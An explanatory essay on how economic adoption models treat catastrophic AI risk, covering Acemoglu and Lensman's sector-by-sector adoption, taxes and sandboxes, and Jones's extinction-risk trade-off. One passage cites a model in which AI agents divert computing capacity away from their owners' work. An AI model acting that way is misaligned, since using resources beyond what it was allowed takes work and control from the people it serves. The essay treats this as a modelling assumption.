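# How economic models of technology adoption treat catastrophic risk from AI

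## What does it mean to assume a catastrophic risk or to derive it?

An adoption model describes mathematically who switches to a new technology, when, and how the switch affects output and welfare. Economists have built such models for decades. Some explain how farmers learn about new methods from one another; others deal with products, such as telephones, that become more useful as more people own them. Other economists study rare disasters, including how a small chance of collapse affects share prices and how much a society should pay to avert it. Economists had a reason to combine the two subjects when studying artificial intelligence, since it may raise productivity in almost every sector and may also, some experts fear, cause a catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, knew of no earlier work on both the speed of adoption across sectors and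 society's gradual learning about the danger.

A modeller can assume the probability of a disaster or derive it. An assumed probability is a fixed number, say 10 per cent, that nothing in the model can change. Economists call this exogenous. The probability is endogenous if it depends on what firms, users or developers choose to do, so that the modeller has to solve the model to find it. If adoption cannot change the probability, the model cannot show that slower adoption makes a disaster less likely, however large the disaster.

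### The planner and the market

Economists usually solve an adoption model twice. In one solution, an imagined planner makes everyone's choices to maximise social welfare, which in the simplest models is total output minus expected damage. In the other, called the decentralised equilibrium, each firm or person chooses for itself, taking the others' behaviour as given.

The solution of a hypothetical planner serves as a benchmark, and the gap between it and the equilibrium measures how much welfare is lost when adopters choose separately. The usual cause is an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others and that the chooser ignores. For a dangerous technology, social damages are all losses from a disaster, whoever bears them, and private damages are the part that falls on the adopter. If private damages are smaller than social damages, firms have too little reason to hold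 back. Comparing the two also determines the size of a corrective (or Pigouvian) tax, which charges each adopter for the harm its choice does to others so that it takes that harm into account.

Several recent economic models of AI have this structure. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes a firm that decides how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defending it against breaches. Part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders. The planner's problem is the firm's problem with more weight on breaches, and the planner never deploys more AI than the firm does. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The planner counts the loss from ruin twice because both players would suffer it.

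The externality is easier to miss when there are many adopters. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models people who delegate some of their thinking to AI. Each person takes the risk to the whole system as given and ignores the small amount their own use adds, which need not be reckless because one person's effect is so small. The market in this model also adopts more AI than a planner would choose for a second reason, unrelated to catastrophe. Heavier use raises the standard of performance against which everyone competes, so people adopt more than they would all prefer. A finding that the market adopts too much AI is therefore not necessarily about catastrophic risk.

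### Four quantities inside the word "risk"

A modeller can assume or derive each of four things separately, so calling a whole model's risk "exogenous" often leaves it unclear which of them the term refers to.

The probability of disaster is a single number in a one-period model. Models that run through time use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) gives the standard treatment. Over a short interval, the chance of disaster is the hazard rate, λ, times the length of the interval. If λ is constant, the average wait is 1/λ. A constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year therefore means an average wait of 20 years and a 37 per cent chance of getting through those 20 years without a disaster.

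Another element is the size of the damage, meaning how bad the disaster is wherever it occurs. This could be the output lost in each firm that uses the technology, or a fixed loss such as the death of everyone.

Exposure is how much would be lost if a disaster struck now, given how widely the technology is used. A fault that stops every AI-run factory does far more damage when there are ten thousand such factories than when there are ten. The total loss can therefore grow with adoption even if the modeller fixes both the hazard rate and the damage per factory. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, for example, the loss depends on adoption but the hazard rate does not.

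Finally, society's belief about the danger can change while the technology stays the same, because people may not know whether it is dangerous at all. Suppose they give even odds that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would have a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten years without a disaster, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lowers their belief from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. It falls because a dangerous technology would go that long without a disaster only 37 per cent of the time, whereas a safe one always would. Belief matters to the timing of adoption because waiting may bring information. In *Prevention and Precaution*, Courbage, Peter and colleagues define precaution as action against potential harm while information is limited and may improve.

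### Endogenous to whom?

Economists use "endogenous" for two different situations. In one, a single decision-maker knows how its actions change the risk and sets the level of risk along with its other choices. In the other, nobody chooses the risk, which is a by-product of many separate decisions.

Polasky and colleagues study a fishery with a single manager, who sells fish at a constant price and decides how many to leave in the sea. With no threat of disaster, the best policy is to hold the stock s at the level where G′(s) = r. Here G′(s) is the natural growth added by one more fish, and r is the rate at which the manager discounts future income. If an event that kills all the fish has a constant hazard rate λ, the condition becomes G′(s) = r + λ. The manager then fishes the stock down further, because fish left in the sea may die before they can be caught. If growth is s(1 − s), with the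 sea's capacity set at 1, and r and λ are both 5 per cent, the best stock falls from 0.475 to 0.45.

If the hazard rate rises as the stock shrinks, the manager also has a reason to fish less, because doing so lowers the risk of collapse. Polasky and colleagues find that the net effect on fishing could then go in either direction. They next replace the collapse with a milder event, after which the fish survive but grow more slowly. This threat doesn't change how much the manager fishes beforehand if the hazard rate is fixed, but it always makes the manager fish less if the rate depends on the stock. The same fishery can therefore yield more fishing, an ambiguous effect, no change or less fishing, depending on how the modeller specifies the threat. The "no change" result relies on a constant price, which makes an extra fish in the sea worth the same before and after the event. Polasky and colleagues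 also point out that the manager in their model never learns about the hazard rate.

One manager bears every consequence in this fishery, so there is no externality for a tax to correct. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) deals with the other situation, in which people's actions affect one another. The paper is about financial markets but begins with the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that its operators closed it for over 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and the pushes of a thousand people walking at random should cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their balance at the same moment, which moved the bridge further. The engineers' tests found that the wobble hardly grew until 156 people were on the bridge, and then rose sharply with ten more.

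In this story, a gust of wind is exogenous, while the wobble is endogenous even though no pedestrian chose it. Danielsson and Shin compare the two to roulette, where bets do not affect the wheel, and poker, where the outcome depends on the other players. They find the same mechanism in the stock market crash of 1987, when funds worth around $100 billion were following formal trading programmes that sold shares as prices fell, and the sales pushed prices down further. *Resilience* (2026), which treats floods and earthquakes as the classic exogenous shocks, likewise holds that the two kinds of risk need substantially different models.

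A model of this second situation still contains an assumption about danger, because the modeler has to choose a risk function, the formula that turns total adoption, or another total of choices, into a probability of disaster. For example, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) derives how much computing capacity AI agents divert from their owners' work. But it assumes that diverting an amount X causes a common loss, one that hits everyone at once, with probability 1 − e^(−ξX), where the number ξ is also assumed.

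### Three ways to put the same disaster into a model

A small example shows what these distinctions do to an answer. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no published model.

In a simple model, many firms, each too small to affect the total, decide whether to adopt a new technology. Their gains from adopting range evenly from 0 to 1, and X is the share of firms that adopt. Those with the most to gain adopt first, so the total gain is X − X²/2. A disaster may follow, and the firms bear none of the damage. Welfare is the total gain minus the expected loss from the disaster.

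| Case | Probability | Loss if disaster strikes | Expected loss | Firms' choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | X = 1, welfare 0.1 | X = 1, welfare 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 2X | 0.4X | X = 1, welfare 0.1 | X = 0.6, welfare 0.18 |
| C | 0.2X | 2 | 0.4X | X = 1, welfare 0.1 | X = 0.6, welfare 0.18 |

In case A, nothing in the model affects the disaster. An example would be a small country that would suffer from an accident abroad whatever its own firms did. The expected loss of 0.4 is large, but it gives the planner no reason to stop any firm from adopting. A tax of 0.4 on each adopter would cut X to 0.6 and welfare from 0.1 to 0.02, because society would lose output without becoming any safer.

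Case B assumes the probability of a catastrophe and derives the exposure, while Case C assumes the loss and derives the probability. In both, the expected loss rises linearly by 0.4 as adoption goes from none to full. Firms ignore this loss, so they all adopt. The planner stops adoption when the next firm's gain, 1 − X, has fallen to 0.4, where X is the share of firms that have adopted. This happens at X = 0.6. In either case, a tax of 0.4 per adopter would lead firms to the same level of adoption.

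For a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average outcome, B and C are therefore the same problem when there is only one period. Their possible outcomes still differ. At X = 0.6, there is a 20 per cent chance of losing 1.2 in case B and a 12 per cent chance of losing 2 in case C, but the average loss is 0.24 in both.

Case C also shows that the planner's choice depends heavily on the risk function. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.2X² instead of 0.2X, it is still 0.2 at full adoption, but the planner chooses X = 0.56. If adoption is harmless up to 90 per cent and the probability then jumps to 0.2, much as the bridge was steady until the crowd reached a certain size, the planner chooses X = 0.9. Data from a world with little adoption might not be enough to distinguish between these formulas.

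Risk aversion alone makes the best X differ between cases B and C. A risk-averse planner dislikes a rare large loss more than a smaller, more frequent one with the same average. Suppose the planner values final output W, net of any loss, at −e^(−W/2), a standard formula for moderate risk aversion. The best X is then about 0.44 in case B and 0.39 in case C. If the planner is more risk-averse and values W at −e^(−W), the best X is 0.34 in case B, and in case C the planner forbids the technology.

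Insurance economists have long made this distinction. Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey, *Prevention and precaution*, distinguishes self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Holding back adoption is self-insurance in case B and self-protection in case C. In the basic model, more risk-averse people always buy more self-insurance, but not always more self-protection, because self-protection costs money even if the disaster still happens and so makes the worst outcome a little worse. For one common type of utility function, Courbage and colleagues report, greater risk aversion raises self-protection only if the initial probability of loss is below one half. Some of the results on self-protection also reverse when the spending comes a period before the loss.

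Who bears the loss also matters. Suppose the law makes each firm bear whatever damage it suffers. If the damage in case B falls only on adopters, each adopter expects to lose 0.4, and firms that would gain less than that stay out without a tax. Now suppose the disaster in case C makes every firm lose 2, whether or not it has adopted. Staying out does not protect a firm, and its own choice barely changes the probability of disaster, so all the firms adopt even though together they bear all the damage.

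The cases also differ in what the planner can learn over time. Suppose nobody knows at first whether the technology is dangerous, and the planner can expand adoption later. In case B the danger does not depend on use, so the planner can keep adoption low, watch for the disaster while there is little to lose, and expand if it doesn't happen. In case C low adoption also helps prevent the disaster, so years without one are much weaker evidence that wide use would be safe.

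Finally, people may react to the risk itself. In case B the probability is 0.2 however many others a firm expects to adopt. In case C a firm must guess how many others will adopt to estimate the probability. If that guess affected its own decision, the risk would feed back into the behaviour that produces it. This feedback could hold adoption down or drive the risk up, depending on how firms respond. In Pinter's model it can be strong enough for the same economy to settle at either a low or a high level of danger.

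## How fast should a technology spread if it may prove disastrous?

Acemoglu and Lensman study a case like B, where the probability of disaster is fixed but the loss grows with adoption. Their model runs over time, so the planner can start small and expand adoption as years pass without a disaster. The model appeared in a working paper in July 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024 with changes to some of the main claims.

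### The sectors, the disaster and the belief

The economy consists of many sectors, each producing with either an old technology or a new one. A sector that keeps the old technology produces Q_O, the quality of that technology. A sector that switches produces αQ_N, where Q_N is the quality of the new technology and α measures how well it suits the sector. Quality grows at the rate g_O for the old technology and at a higher rate, g_N, for the new one. A single risk-neutral household consumes the output and discounts the future at a rate ρ. This rate must exceed g_N, because otherwise future output would have infinite present value and the planner could not compare plans.

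Society initially assigns probability μ(0) to the technology being dangerous. Only a dangerous technology can cause a disaster, which arrives at the hazard rate λ. "Disaster" means that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production. After a disaster, each sector that still uses the new technology does damage worth δ_i Q_N a year, where δ_i varies by sector. The damage rises with Q_N because a more capable technology does more harm when misused.

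When the disaster comes, sectors try to go back to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to. For example, schools that rely on chatbots might be unable to give them up even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

As long as no disaster occurs, the belief μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), by Bayes's rule. The table lists these quantities with the values from Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example. They took these values partly from growth forecasts and a survey of AI experts.

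| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ(0) | initial probability that the technology is dangerous | 0.2 | assumed |
| λ | hazard rate if it is dangerous | 0.05 a year | assumed |
| δ_i | a sector's yearly damage per unit of quality | spread evenly from 1 to 5 | assumed |
| η | chance that a sector cannot switch back | 0.5 | assumed |
| α | how well the new technology suits a sector | 1 | assumed |
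| g_O, g_N | growth of the old and new technologies | 2%; 2.6% or 3.8% | assumed |
| ρ | discount rate | 4% | assumed |
| μ(t) | belief after t years without a disaster | 0.2 falling towards 0 | follows from μ(0), λ and time |
| X | share of sectors using the new technology | 0 rising to 1 | derived from choices |
| D | total damages a year after a disaster | depends on X | derived from choices |

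In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption determines exposure and total damages but not the hazard rate. The disaster would be just as likely to occur if no sector used the technology, but it would then do no damage and would only reveal that the technology was dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the fixed arrival rate mostly as a simplification, though they add that people can come to recognise many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread. The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the working paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution, but said a key goal for later work was to derive the risk from "a decentralized system, rather than taking that risk as given", which would mean letting the arrival rate depend on adoption.

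### When should a sector switch?

The planner can answer this for one sector at a time. Switching gains αQ_N − Q_O this year. The cost is the chance that a disaster strikes during the year, μλ, times the chance η that the sector cannot switch back, times what it then loses. A sector that cannot switch back contributes (α − δ_i)Q_N in every later year, after subtracting the damage it does. This amount grows at g_N, so the whole stream is worth (α − δ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) at the time of the disaster. With the old technology, the sector would have produced a stream worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O). The planner should therefore switch the sector if

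αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is one year's gain, and the right side is the expected loss from one year's exposure. This form of the condition assumes large damages, with δ_i at least equal to α in every sector. A sector's damage after a disaster then cancels out everything it produces with the new technology, so the planner always wants to go back to the old one.

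If α and η are the same in all sectors, the sectors differ only in their damages, and the condition becomes a threshold L. Sectors with δ_i below L should switch and the rest should wait. Dividing the condition by Q_N, and solving for the δ_i at which the two sides are equal, gives

L = α + (ρ − g_N) [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)].

Here q is the logarithm of Q_N/Q_O, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. L rises as society becomes less worried and as the new technology improves relative to the old one. Both happen steadily as long as no disaster occurs, so the sectors switch one after another, starting with the least harmful.

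The condition does not depend on other sectors or on what society might learn next year. Before a disaster, a sector can adopt the technology one year and drop it the next, and using it yields no extra information. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equations, society learns at the same speed whether every sector has switched or none has, although they write that gradual adoption is optimal because it "enables greater learning". A slow start helps because little is at stake while society learns. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) call this kind of learning "learning by waiting", as opposed to "learning by doing", in which society has to scale up a technology to find out about it.

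In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting only provides information, because nobody works on making the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the other common reason for delay, which is to allow time for safety research. An AI laboratory builds up safety knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system. The value of extra time therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan notes nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would wait even if safety research achieved nothing.

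### Forty years or sixty

With the values in the table and g_N at 2.6 per cent, ρ − g_N is 0.014. The two technologies are equally good at the start, so switching brings no benefit and any danger rules it out. L is 0.3, and δ_i is at least 1 in every sector.

After 20 years without a disaster, the new technology is 13 per cent better than the old one and the belief has fallen to 8.4 per cent. The first term in the square brackets is then 53.7 and the second is 44.3, so L is 1 + 0.014 × 9.4, or 1.13. Since the damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the share of sectors below the threshold is 0.13/4, or about 3 per cent. The same calculation for other years gives the following path.

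| Years without a disaster | Belief that the technology is dangerous | Optimal adoption, g_N = 2.6% | Optimal adoption, g_N = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

If there were no danger, every sector would switch as soon as the new technology overtook the old one. Instead, at 2.6 per cent, the first sector waits 18 years and the last waits 43, even though the planner thinks from the start that the technology is probably safe.

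In year 30, using the new technology for a year would give a sector with δ_i = 3 a gain equal to 16 per cent of its annual output with that technology. The chance of a disaster that year is about 0.26 per cent, and if one happened, the sector would have a 50 per cent chance of being able to switch back. If it could not, the loss would be worth about 185 years of that output. The expected loss is therefore about 24 per cent of a year's output, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. The planner lets it switch in year 35.

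Part of this slowness comes from the assumption that the new technology starts out only as good as the old one. If it were 50 per cent better on the first day, then under the same formula 12 per cent of sectors would switch immediately and the last would switch in year 29.

Adoption also accelerates over most of the path. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so each halving of μ roughly doubles the excess of damages over output that the planner will tolerate. The working paper called the optimal path "convex", meaning that it accelerates, while the published abstract, as given in the journal record, calls it "typically convex". If the new technology grows much faster than the old one, adoption can slow down for a while before it accelerates. The working paper stated this condition backwards, contradicting its own proof, and the journal version corrected it. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu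 and Lensman (2024) also consider sectors that differ in α instead of in their damages. Learning then tends to make adoption fast at first and slow later.

### When does faster growth call for slower adoption?

A technology that grows at 3.8 per cent a year is worth much more than one that grows at 2.6 per cent, yet the model's planner takes almost 60 years to adopt the faster-growing one everywhere (last column of the table).

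A sector that cannot switch back after a disaster does net damage of (δ_i − α)Q_N every year for ever. This damage grows at g_N and the planner discounts it at ρ, so the total, valued at the time of the disaster, is the first year's net damage times 1/(ρ − g_N). That multiplier is about 71 when g_N is 2.6 per cent and 500 when it is 3.8 per cent. Switching a year earlier brings only one year's gain, so the planner gives up little by delaying compared with the harm that delay may avoid. As g_N approaches ρ, the multiplier grows without limit and optimal adoption falls to zero.

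In their published abstract, Acemoglu and Lensman say that faster growth slows optimal adoption if damages are "large and proportional" to the new technology's productivity. They mentioned only proportionality in the working paper's abstract, but removing either condition reverses the result.

To test the assumption that damage is proportional, Acemoglu and Lensman fix each sector's yearly damage at its initial level, so it no longer grows as the technology improves. The faster-growing technology should then spread faster, and both versions should spread much faster than in the main example. They argue that growing damages better describe many of the dangers people fear from generative AI. That seems right for cyberattacks, which become more effective as the attacker's tools improve. It is less obvious for mass unemployment, since the number of people who can lose their jobs is limited.

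Damage after a disaster is "large" if it exceeds the sector's output with the new technology. If δ_i is smaller than α, even a sector that cannot switch back still makes a positive contribution, which will eventually overtake what the old technology could have produced. The harm from being unable to switch back is therefore temporary, and faster growth shortens it. Under the appendix's general formula, a sector with δ_i = 0.5 adopts the new technology after about eight and a half years if g_N is 2.6 per cent, and after only two years if it is 3.8 per cent. For a sector with δ_i = 4, the same increase in g_N lengthens the wait from 40 years to 54. Whether rapid progress is a reason for caution therefore depends on the sector.

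Some delay is still optimal when damages are small, as long as the new technology's early advantage is also small. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when society is unsure how large the damages would be, any chance of large damages lengthens the optimal delay, even if the expected damage is small.

In the numerical example, the result also requires g_N to be close to ρ. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives 43 years to full adoption at 2.6 per cent growth, 41 years at 3 per cent, 44 at 3.4 per cent and 59 at 3.8 per cent. A modest increase from 2.6 per cent would therefore speed up adoption slightly. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that for every growth rate there is a date after which faster growth means less adoption, but at 2.6 per cent this date is about 250 years away, long after every sector has switched.

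Raising the discount rate ρ from 4 to 5 per cent reverses the order, so that the slower technology takes about 36 years to reach every sector and the faster one about 32. Faster progress can call for slower adoption in this model, but in the example that result depends on a gap of 0.2 percentage points between two numbers that economists cannot measure that precisely.

### What firms do instead

In the decentralised equilibrium, one firm in each sector, instead of the planner, chooses the technology to maximise its own profits. The firm keeps all of the sector's output but bears only private damages γ_i, which are no larger than the social damages δ_i. Its switching condition is the planner's with γ_i in place of δ_i, so it switches once L rises above γ_i, which is too early if γ_i is smaller than δ_i.

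In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the damage a sector bears (γ_i) equal to the square root of the damage it does (δ_i). A sector that does damage of 4 therefore bears 2 of it, while one that does damage of 1 bears it all. At 2.6 per cent growth, the first firms switch in year 18, just when the planner would want them to. But by year 30, 92 per cent of sectors use the new technology in the market outcome, compared with 29 per cent under the planner. At 3.8 per cent growth, the shares in year 30 are 37 per cent in the market outcome and 14 per cent under the planner. Like the planner, firms are cautious for the first two decades, because in this example they bear a good part of the damage themselves. Most of the welfare loss comes from the rapid adoption that follows.

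When the most harmful sectors are also the ones in which firms bear the most damage, firms adopt the technology in the right order and only the timing is wrong. In other cases the order can be wrong too. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

Suppose there are two firms, again with g_N at 2.6 per cent. A social media platform would do damage of 5 but bear only 1 of it, while a bank would do damage of 2 and bear it all. Left alone, the platform switches to the new technology in year 18 and the bank in year 29. The planner would also have the bank switch in year 29, but would delay the platform until year 43. Counting adopters would not reveal this kind of error, because the wrong sectors may be using the technology even when the number using it at a given time is right.

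### A tax for each sector, one tax for all, or a ban

A charge for using the new technology before any disaster can correct the firm's choice. Acemoglu and Lensman derive the right charge for sector i:

τ_i = μλη_i (δ_i − γ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

The tax equals the expected damage that the firm would leave to others by using the technology for one more year. It is higher in sectors where adoption is harder to reverse or where the firm escapes more of the damage. For a firm with δ_i = 4 and γ_i = 2, the tax starts at 71 per cent of what the sector would produce with the new technology. It falls to 20 per cent by year 29, when the firm would switch without the tax, and to 12 per cent by year 40, when the firm switches with it.

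The tax falls steadily as a share of output. Its absolute level falls as society grows more confident that the technology is safe, but rises as improving technology increases the damage at stake. This level eventually falls to zero if λ is greater than g_N, as in the example. If a dangerous technology took an average of 40 years to cause a disaster, λ would be 2.5 per cent. With g_N at 2.6 per cent, the absolute tax would then keep rising forever, even as society became more certain that the technology was safe.

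Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes that firms would pay only after a disaster. Firms in the model already abandon the new technology at that point if they can, so a government would have little reason to collect such a tax, and firms might not believe that it would.

A regulator may not know enough to set a different tax for each sector, and a uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if sectors with higher social damages also have higher private damages. Because every firm pays the same charge, the tax can delay adoption but cannot make a firm with lower private damages adopt after one with higher private damages. For example, a uniform tax high enough to delay adoption by the platform until year 43 would also delay the bank until at least then.

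Acemoglu and Lensman work out the extreme case in which private damages are lowest in exactly the sectors where social damages are highest. The best uniform tax then keeps every firm from adopting the technology until a certain date, when they all adopt at once. In their example, where damages average 3, that date is year 35. Even the safest sectors wait until then, although the planner would have let them adopt 17 years earlier.

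Acemoglu and Lensman call the alternative a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with social damages below some threshold may use the new technology freely, while the others may not use it until a set date. If the regulator lets the bank choose when to switch and bans the platform from using the new technology until year 43, both switch at the right time. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox always improves on the unregulated market if every firm bears less than the full damage. In the extreme case just described, a sandbox can do at least as well as any uniform tax, because banning all sectors until year 35 would have the same effect as the tax. They generally favour combining a tax with a sandbox, since the tax adjusts the timing among firms while the ban changes the order in which they adopt.

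The name "sandbox" can mislead, because nobody learns anything from the sandbox in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where the belief improves at the same rate inside and outside it. Real regulatory sandboxes are controlled settings in which companies can try out new products, partly so that the companies and the regulator can learn from the trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, report that by 2020 regulators in over 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology, and that Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's policy is closer to the Act's other main feature, stricter rules for high-risk uses, and they cite the Act's risk categories as evidence that regulators can know enough about damages to separate uses by risk.

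Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who cannot tell what a company has learned about its technology, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. They find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator caps how far the technology may expand in each period and revises the cap as new information arrives, while the company remains free to go more slowly if it privately learns bad news. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, everyone sees the same evidence, so a regulator who knows the damages can work out the whole path of taxes in advance and then only has to check each year that no disaster has happened.

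Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution lists some reasons for faster adoption that the model leaves out. A rival country might have less reliable safety procedures, and a central regulator might increase the danger, for example by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. The model's constant hazard rate rules out both effects, so it cannot be used to judge whether a tax or a ban would backfire in these ways.

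### A planner who dislikes risk

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral, and waits only because some damage is permanent and information arrives in the meantime. Risk neutrality makes the model much simpler, since each sector's choice then depends only on its own expected gains and losses. But it also leaves out any extra aversion to very large losses, which most people would consider central to judging a catastrophe.

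Acemoglu and Lensman note in the journal version that their results would be identical if each sector faced its own separate disaster, with the same beliefs about each one. This is because a risk-neutral planner considers only the expected losses, not whether they occur together. A hundred unrelated accidents spread over many decades count the same as one disaster that strikes a hundred sectors on a single day, if the expected losses are equal. For a risk-averse planner, the common disaster would be worse. Each sector that switched would add more to the danger if many others were already exposed, so the planner could no longer decide about one sector at a time.

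In the example, the planner has put the new technology into 71 per cent of sectors by year 39, at 2.6 per cent growth. If a disaster struck then, half of these sectors could not switch back, and the damage they did would cancel out the economy's entire output. The planner still expands adoption because the chance of a disaster in that year is only 0.17 per cent.

With logarithmic utility, a standard formula for moderate risk aversion, consuming nothing is infinitely bad, so no gain could justify any chance of it. A planner with such preferences would never adopt the new technology in any sector where damages exceed output. Even if only a few of these sectors could not switch back, their damages would grow faster than the output of the rest of the economy, eventually leaving nothing to consume. This result is partly an artefact of letting damages grow without limit and subtracting them from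 output one for one, but it means that making the model risk-averse requires changing more than the utility function.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares many scenarios for AI that could greatly speed up growth or destroy humanity, and reports that its results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. If the coefficient of risk aversion, θ, is above 1, which the paper calls realistic, the planner would avoid developing such AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. Logarithmic utility corresponds to θ = 1, and Acemoglu and Lensman's risk neutrality to θ = 0.

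Greater risk aversion, however, would not slow everything down by the same proportion, because θ in the standard formula also measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When θ is above 1, faster growth makes the planner discount future gains more heavily, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model it makes the planner discount them less. Their argument that a short delay hardly matters when growth is fast depends on that lower discounting, so a risk-averse planner would need a different reason to adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly.

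## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Risk aversion, which Acemoglu and Lensman leave out, largely determines how much extinction risk faster growth is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a planner should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. The paper was released as a working paper in November 2023 and published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. A single planner decides for everyone, so the model has no firms, separate adopters or externality.

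### When to stop using the AI

Using the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate it makes possible. Each year of use also carries a risk δ of extinction, so the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). (In Acemoglu and Lensman's model δ stood for damage; here it is a risk.) To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The planner therefore chooses T to maximise

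e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today, u(c) is the utility of living for a year with consumption c, and being dead counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate only multiply this expression by a constant, so they do not affect the choice.

Suppose the planner considers one more year of use. The expected loss is δu(c), the chance of extinction times everything that people would lose. The gain is gcu′(c), where gc is the extra consumption and u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of it. The planner should stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by δcu′(c) gives Jones's rule:

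v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(cu′(c)).

Here c* is the level of consumption at which to stop, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. An American life is usually valued at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left, which is about six times the yearly consumption per person of about $40,000.

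If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and the planner should use the AI until consumption has grown enough to raise v from 6 to 10. How much growth that takes depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, θ. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), consumption has to grow 55-fold. With θ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 when today's consumption is set to 1, so consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent.

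| Risk aversion θ | Years of use, δ = 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction | Years of use, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With growth (g) of 10 per cent and an extinction risk (δ) of 2 per cent a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts using AI. At this growth rate, starting is worthwhile whenever δ is below one sixth of g, or 1.67 per cent a year. Risk aversion (θ) does not affect that threshold, only how long the planner continues.

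Jones also points out that rich and poor people would disagree about how much risk to accept. With θ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent, while someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept at most 0.8 per cent.

The model assumes a yearly risk of extinction, δ, and Jones calls the two values "completely made up". The total risk also depends on T, the number of years the planner chooses to use the AI. A safer AI can therefore make extinction more likely, because the planner uses it for longer, an effect that a model with an assumed total risk could not show. If engineers halved δ from 1 to 0.5 per cent, a planner with logarithmic utility would use the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise from 33 to 50 per cent. With θ = 2, it would rise from 4.4 to 5.3 per cent. The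 planner would still be better off in both cases.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. With θ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units of utility, and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. If the only alternative were to live at today's standard forever, the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction for infinite consumption.

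In Jones's second model, the economy grows even without AI, with consumption rising by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people dying each year. The planner either adopts the AI permanently or never uses it, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept. A "singularity" here means that consumption becomes infinite at once.

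| Risk aversion θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With θ = 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk for a singularity is one in 14 rather than one in seven, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same ceiling on utility. With θ at or below 1 there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

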